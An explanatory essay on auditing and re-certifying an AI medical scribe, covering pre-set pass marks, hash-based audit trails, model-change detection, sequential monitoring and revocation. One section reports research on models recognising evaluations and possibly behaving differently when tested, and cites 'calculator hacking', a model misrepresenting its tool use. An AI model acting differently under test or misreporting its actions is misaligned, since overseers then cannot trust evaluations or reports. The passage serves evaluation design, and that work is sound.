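A vendor that already knows its score can choose a pass mark just below it. It can also run several tests and report only the best result. Suppose a mediocre assistant has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the vendor runs five unrelated tests, the chance that the assistant passes at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

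The FDA's approach is to fix the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer makes the change. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the criteria themselves instead of confirming the company's choice. In the sample certificate, the auditor anchored the pass marks 12 days before the test, so anyone can check that they came first. The auditor should also anchor a list of all the planned tests, because otherwise the vendor could leave out the ones it failed.

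Medical research offers some evidence that this helps. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), studied large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

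### Conditions nobody checks

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with a CE mark while filling many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had assessed the company's quality system but announced its inspections in advance. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies for medical devices make unannounced visits at least once every three years. Surprise visits would have had a better chance of finding the wrong silicone, though this is a judgement about one case, not a measured effect.

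The auditor's software can check much of an AI certificate continuously instead. It can compare the prompt's hash in each day's entries with the hash in the certificate, and detect a missing anchor within a day. People still have to check other conditions. If the hospital's reviewers are too busy to check their 300 notes, hashes can't show how many omissions the review would have found. The sample certificate therefore makes a missed monthly check grounds for suspension, even if nothing else seems wrong.

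For every condition, the auditor should state who checks it, how often, and what happens if it fails. If the auditor can't specify all three, it is better to drop the condition and reduce the claim accordingly, because readers may otherwise rely on a protection that nobody provides.

### Readers who see only the mark

A clinician with 25 notes to sign won't open a certificate to see whether it covers a telephone consultation. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports, which helps people who read them. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling mention its change plan, describe the changes made so far and the device's current performance, and explain how users will learn of new changes. Neither source shows that busy readers take this information in.

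Software can check some of a certificate's conditions automatically. Web browsers already warn users when a website's certificate has expired or covers a different address. The hospital's chart system could check each draft in the same way. If the patient is a child or the model's hash doesn't match the one on the certificate, the system would remove the certification mark and label the draft "uncertified".

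Even a valid mark may give clinicians too much confidence. In the sample certificate, drafts omitted the allergy for two of the 100 test consultations that mentioned one. A more useful label would read "Certified for adult visits. Check allergies before signing." The hospital can test this wording by showing 50 clinicians a draft with a missing allergy, with the label for some and without it for the others. If those who see the label find the omission less often, the hospital should remove the label.

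## Deciding when a certified system must be tested again

The certificate for the hospital's assistant is valid until March 2027, but it may become inaccurate long before then. Four kinds of event should make the auditor ask whether the September test results still apply, and the audit trail can provide a sign of each.

| Trigger | Example | Signal in the trail |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the system | The vendor rewords the prompt | A hash differs from the one on the certificate |
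| A shift in how or on whom people use it | More visits take place by telephone | The mix of clinics, ages or visit types moves |
| An incident | A patient reacts to penicillin | An incident entry links to a draft |
| Elapsed time | Six months pass | The expiry date arrives |

For a changed model, software can compare every draft's entry with the certificate:

```
                   weights      prompt
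certificate 0031   6fa17c09…    0e67b4d9…
draft, 2 October   6fa17c09…    0e67b4d9…   match
draft, 3 October   b27d40e1…    0e67b4d9…   weights differ → uncertified
```

The auditor then learns of the new model from the first draft that model writes, provided the model company reports its weights truthfully. If the company doesn't, only re-runs or a change in the outputs will reveal the switch.

Deciding whether an incident calls for a new test takes more judgement. At the failure rate in the September test, about 380 drafts a day contain a serious omission, so one missing allergy does not contradict the certificate, though the hospital should still investigate it. A new test makes sense if such errors have become more common than the certificate allows, or if the error is a kind the tests never covered, such as leaving out an allergy that the patient's husband mentioned.

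### A procedure for sorting changes

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger re-certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting to changes. The hospital, the vendor and the auditor should therefore agree on a procedure before the first dispute. This one would suit a drafting assistant:

```
1  Could the change affect a draft, or who uses the assistant on whom?
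     no   → NO TEST. Record the change and the reason.
2  Is the model new or unknown, or the use outside the permitted one?
     yes  → FULL TEST
3  Can the vendor list beforehand which tests the change could affect?
     no   → FULL TEST
     yes  → PARTIAL TEST: those tests, plus a random fifth of the others
4  Did the partial test miss a pass mark or show a surprise?
     yes  → FULL TEST
     no   → Update the hashes and keep the old expiry date.
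```

Keeping the old expiry date prevents a vendor from using a series of partial tests to extend the validity of one full test for years. The vendor has an incentive to answer "no" to the first question, so the auditor should check a random sample of those answers every few months.

**A reworded prompt.** Suppose version 32 of the prompt adds a heading for allergies. The model and the permitted use stay the same, and the vendor expects the change to affect omitted and invented allergies. This calls for a partial test. The random fifth matters because a new prompt can also affect things the vendor didn't expect. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* tested a prompt rewritten to demand completeness, because omissions were the main problem. Omissions fell from 32% to 29% of the clinical details on one model but rose from 24%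 to 40% on another. Both results come from a single simulated case, so chance may explain part of the difference, but they are a good reason to test a prompt on the model that will use it. If the vendor rewrites the whole prompt, it can't predict which tests are relevant, so the assistant needs a full test.

A certified system needs a full test whenever its model changes, even if the supplier makes the change silently or describes it as an upgrade. When the same researchers moved to a newer model, omissions fell from 21.6% to 9.3% across five simulated cases, but invented content rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. The increase was not statistically significant, but a test that reported only overall accuracy would have hidden it.

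If the model company doesn't sign statements about its weights, the vendor has to infer a change from the outputs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this by sending the letter "x" to each service every hour and requesting one token with its log probabilities, the model's scores for the most likely tokens. They compared each day's average scores with the previous day's. At the prices they used, this costs about 14 cents a year.

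One study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a vendor that relies on one endpoint would see a suspected change about every 14 months. However, 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned.

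Other methods need only the text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model alters the answer, and reports trying it on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that such prompts may need replacing after each change, and instead uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints.

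After an alarm, the vendor should ask the model company for an explanation. If the company can prove that the weights are the same and only its servers changed, a partial test is enough. If it refuses to explain, the procedure treats the model as unknown and requires a full test.

When the children's clinic starts using the assistant, every hash still matches, so the new use has to be detected from the deployment label and the patients' ages. The existing certificate excludes children's visits, so they need a full test with new consultations, but it stays in force for adults. The adult consultations would not test the riskiest parts of the children's notes, because parents often speak for the child and many doses depend on the child's weight.

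Existing evidence is limited because only 18 of the 356 notes that physicians rated in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues came from paediatrics. Even if none of the 18 had contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors in paediatric notes could have been as high as 15%. The medical director's temporary waiver for the children's clinic records that the hospital accepted this risk, but it does not extend the certificate.

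### How many cases a repeat test needs

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The largest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is:

```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05   →   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001
```

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, or 10 of the hospital's notes a day. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases, and it holds only if the cases are independent. If the 3,000 cases came from actors reading each of 30 scripts 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, which would raise the limit to nearly 10%.

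Comparing two versions takes more work. The certified version omitted the allergy in 2 of 100 test consultations. Suppose its true rate is 2% and the new version's is 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the auditor needs:

```
cases per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02×0.98 + 0.03×0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)²
                  = 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001
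                  ≈ 3,800
```

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With 500 cases per version, the chance of detecting the rise is about 17%, and with 100 it is below 10%. The auditor can save some effort by running both versions on the same consultations. If half of the old version's failures recur in the new one, about 2,400 consultations are enough, but the old version must still be available.

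Large declines are much easier to find. Fewer than 150 cases per version would reveal a rise from 2% to 10%. A test small enough to be practical before each release can therefore catch large declines, but the hospital has to look for small ones in the notes it produces every day.

### Looking at the data every month

Repeated monitoring raises the risk of a false alarm, because random variation can cross the threshold on any test. If the hospital tests each month's notes at the 5% level, an unchanged assistant has a 1 − 0.95^12 = 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. If the hospital instead tests all the notes collected so far each time, the chance grows more slowly but still reaches about 19% after 10 tests and 37% after 100.

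Sequential tests allow for this. They date back at least to Abraham Wald's work in 1945, according to *WATCH* (2025), and as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, recent versions remain valid whenever the observer decides to stop. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet. The safety officer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the assistant omits 2% of allergies. After each note from a visit where an allergy came up, her stake changes:

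```
allergy omitted     stake × 1.5       (3% ÷ 2%)
allergy included    stake × 0.9898    (97% ÷ 98%)

average if the rate is 2%:   0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.9898 = 1
```

If the rate is 2%, the bet is fair, and the chance that her dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, even if she checks after every note for ten years. If the rate is 3%, she reaches $20 after roughly 1,400 notes on average, and if it is 6%, after a little over 200. The certificate should set the 2% as a limit, because an estimate from 100 consultations is too imprecise to bet against.

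The simple version reacts slowly to a late change because, after a year of good notes, the stake has shrunk to a fraction of a cent and takes a long time to recover. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a dollar before each observation. The threshold then controls how often false alarms occur. With a threshold of $10,000, the hospital would review at least 10,000 notes, on average, before a false alarm.

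Their method can also change what it bets on as notes arrive, which helps when nobody knows what will go wrong. They tried it on AI scribe drafts and clinicians' edits from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, covering 60 days on either side of a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update substantially sooner than monitors that followed a fixed measure. One of them also described the difference, which was that clinicians restructured the notes or removed redundant text less often after the update.

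The rheumatologists regarded this update as an improvement, so an alarm alone is a poor reason to suspend a certificate. Clinicians may edit less because the drafts are better or because they have stopped reading carefully, and someone has to compare a sample of drafts with the recordings to find out which.

### Why a pass may not carry over

The auditor should write new cases for each full test, since a vendor could tune its prompt to any that it has already seen.

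An accurate test result can also become misleading if the mix of patients changes. Suppose the assistant makes serious errors in 2% of visits with few medications and 8% of visits with many. If one visit in ten involves many medications, the overall rate is 2.6%. If that share grows to four in ten, the overall rate rises to 4.4%, although the assistant has not changed. The auditor can report a rate for each group, so that the hospital can recalculate the overall rate each month using the mix of visits recorded in its audit trail.

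The third problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests by showing them 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the output would serve a real user or an evaluator, and the share of "evaluation" answers was used as a score. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be chance. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

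These figures measure what models can recognise when asked. They don't show that models notice the same things unprompted or act on them. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When they used GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, depending on the type of evaluation, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

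A model's recognition of a test matters less if the same clue also occurs in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If an odd request makes the model suspect a test, the same request from a real patient would probably do so too. If the clue is a chart belonging to "Test Patient 14", the model may behave differently only in the test. Neither set of measurements covered medical scribes, so whether recognizing a test changes their notes is unknown.

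### Replaying real visits

The best available remedy for test awareness is to test with material from real use. Williams and colleagues took logged conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. On all three measures of test awareness, the rates in these replays were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

The hospital could also replay last month's encrypted transcripts through the new version, if patients' consent and local law allow it. The replay would also need the stored snapshot of each patient's medication list. The new version would draft each note again, and reviewers would compare the draft with the recording, but no one would file it. This method suits a drafting assistant because most of the assistant's work is a single step from transcript to draft.

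When the frequency of a type of undesired output changed by at least half, replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays' frequency estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming no change, partly because many rates had barely changed.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service. The hospital should therefore first replay the current version and check that the error rate in the replay matches the rate in that version's real notes.

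No replay will catch every failure. An error that occurs once in 10 million notes is unlikely to appear in a sample of thousands. Adult transcripts provide no evidence about children, and past visits can't show how clinicians will use a new feature.

### Suspension, revocation and reinstatement

Once a trigger has cast doubt on a certificate, the auditor should decide whether people may still rely on it, because the vendor would lose business by suspending it.

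| Step | When | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A condition fails or a serious doubt arises | The auditor's software, then a person who confirms or lifts it | At once, with a review in one working day |
| Revocation | The assistant fails a full test, or the vendor deceived the auditor | A senior auditor, after hearing the vendor | Within two weeks |
| Reinstatement | The vendor has fixed the cause and passed the required test | An auditor who did not advise on the fix | When the result is in |

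Suspension can be quick because it is reversible, but it may still come after the certificate has lapsed. If the model changed on 3 October and the suspension comes on 20 October, the system will have produced about 170,000 notes in between. The hospital can use the trail to list them, then check a sample to decide whether to review the rest.

Clinicians also have to learn of the decision. The same problem has existed on the web for decades, because a browser may keep accepting a website's certificate after a thief has stolen the site's key. The issuer can publish a revocation list for browsers to download, but the list can be large and is always slightly out of date. Alternatively, the browser can check each certificate with the issuer, but many browsers have accepted the certificate when no answer arrived, so an attacker could keep using a revoked certificate by blocking the reply.

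The industry has therefore moved towards certificates that expire quickly. New web certificates have been limited to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit falls to 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, also offers certificates that last about six days. If someone steals one of their keys, the certificate soon becomes useless even if nobody revokes it.

A website can renew its certificate automatically in seconds, whereas a full test of the assistant takes weeks. The hospital can get the same benefit by separating the test from the confirmation that its conditions still hold. The certificate lasts six months, and each day the auditor's software signs a short statement:

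```
certificate 0031    status: valid
issued              6 October, 06:00
expires             7 October, 12:00
checked             hashes match, anchors present, monthly review done
```

The chart system displays the certification mark only while it holds a current statement. If the auditor suspends the certificate, the mark disappears within 30 hours even if the warning never arrives, and an urgent notice can remove it within minutes. If the auditor's server breaks down, the label should change to "status unknown" while the assistant keeps working, so that the fault doesn't leave every clinic without drafts.

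Patients and other hospitals need a public source of audit information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could run a live tracker showing each company's policies, its lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Suspensions would belong there too, with their dates and reasons.

### The cost of testing and the cost of waiting

Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often auditors check something to how quickly it changes. They would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor settings and behaviour continuously.

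A rough calculation supports this mixture. Suppose a full test costs $40,000, a partial test $8,000 and a year of note reviews $30,000. The vendor changes its prompt 12 times a year, and one change raises the share of allergies omitted from 2% to 10%. If 1,000 visits a day involve an allergy, that change adds 80 omissions a day.

| Policy | Yearly cost | Extra omissions in drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every six months | $80,000 | About 7,200 |
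| The same, plus sequential review of 300 allergy notes a month | $110,000 | About 800 |
| The same, plus a partial test before each change | $206,000 | Usually none |

The first row assumes that the fault lasts three months on average before the next full test. In practice, clinicians would correct many of these drafts and would probably complain before that test. The review is by far the best value, since it removes almost 90% of the extra omissions for $30,000. The partial tests cost another $96,000 to prevent the remaining 800, or $120 each. That seems reasonable for an error that can kill a patient, but it wouldn't be for a change that affected only the layout of a note.

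Frequent testing also delays improvements. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, physicians welcomed upgrades that came after a pilot, including one that stopped the scribe from listing the same diagnosis repeatedly. A vendor that faces a $40,000 test for every new model may keep using an inferior one for months. The hospital can reduce the delay by letting the vendor cover several minor changes with one partial test. Urgent security fixes should go live immediately, with the drafts labelled "uncertified" until the test is complete.
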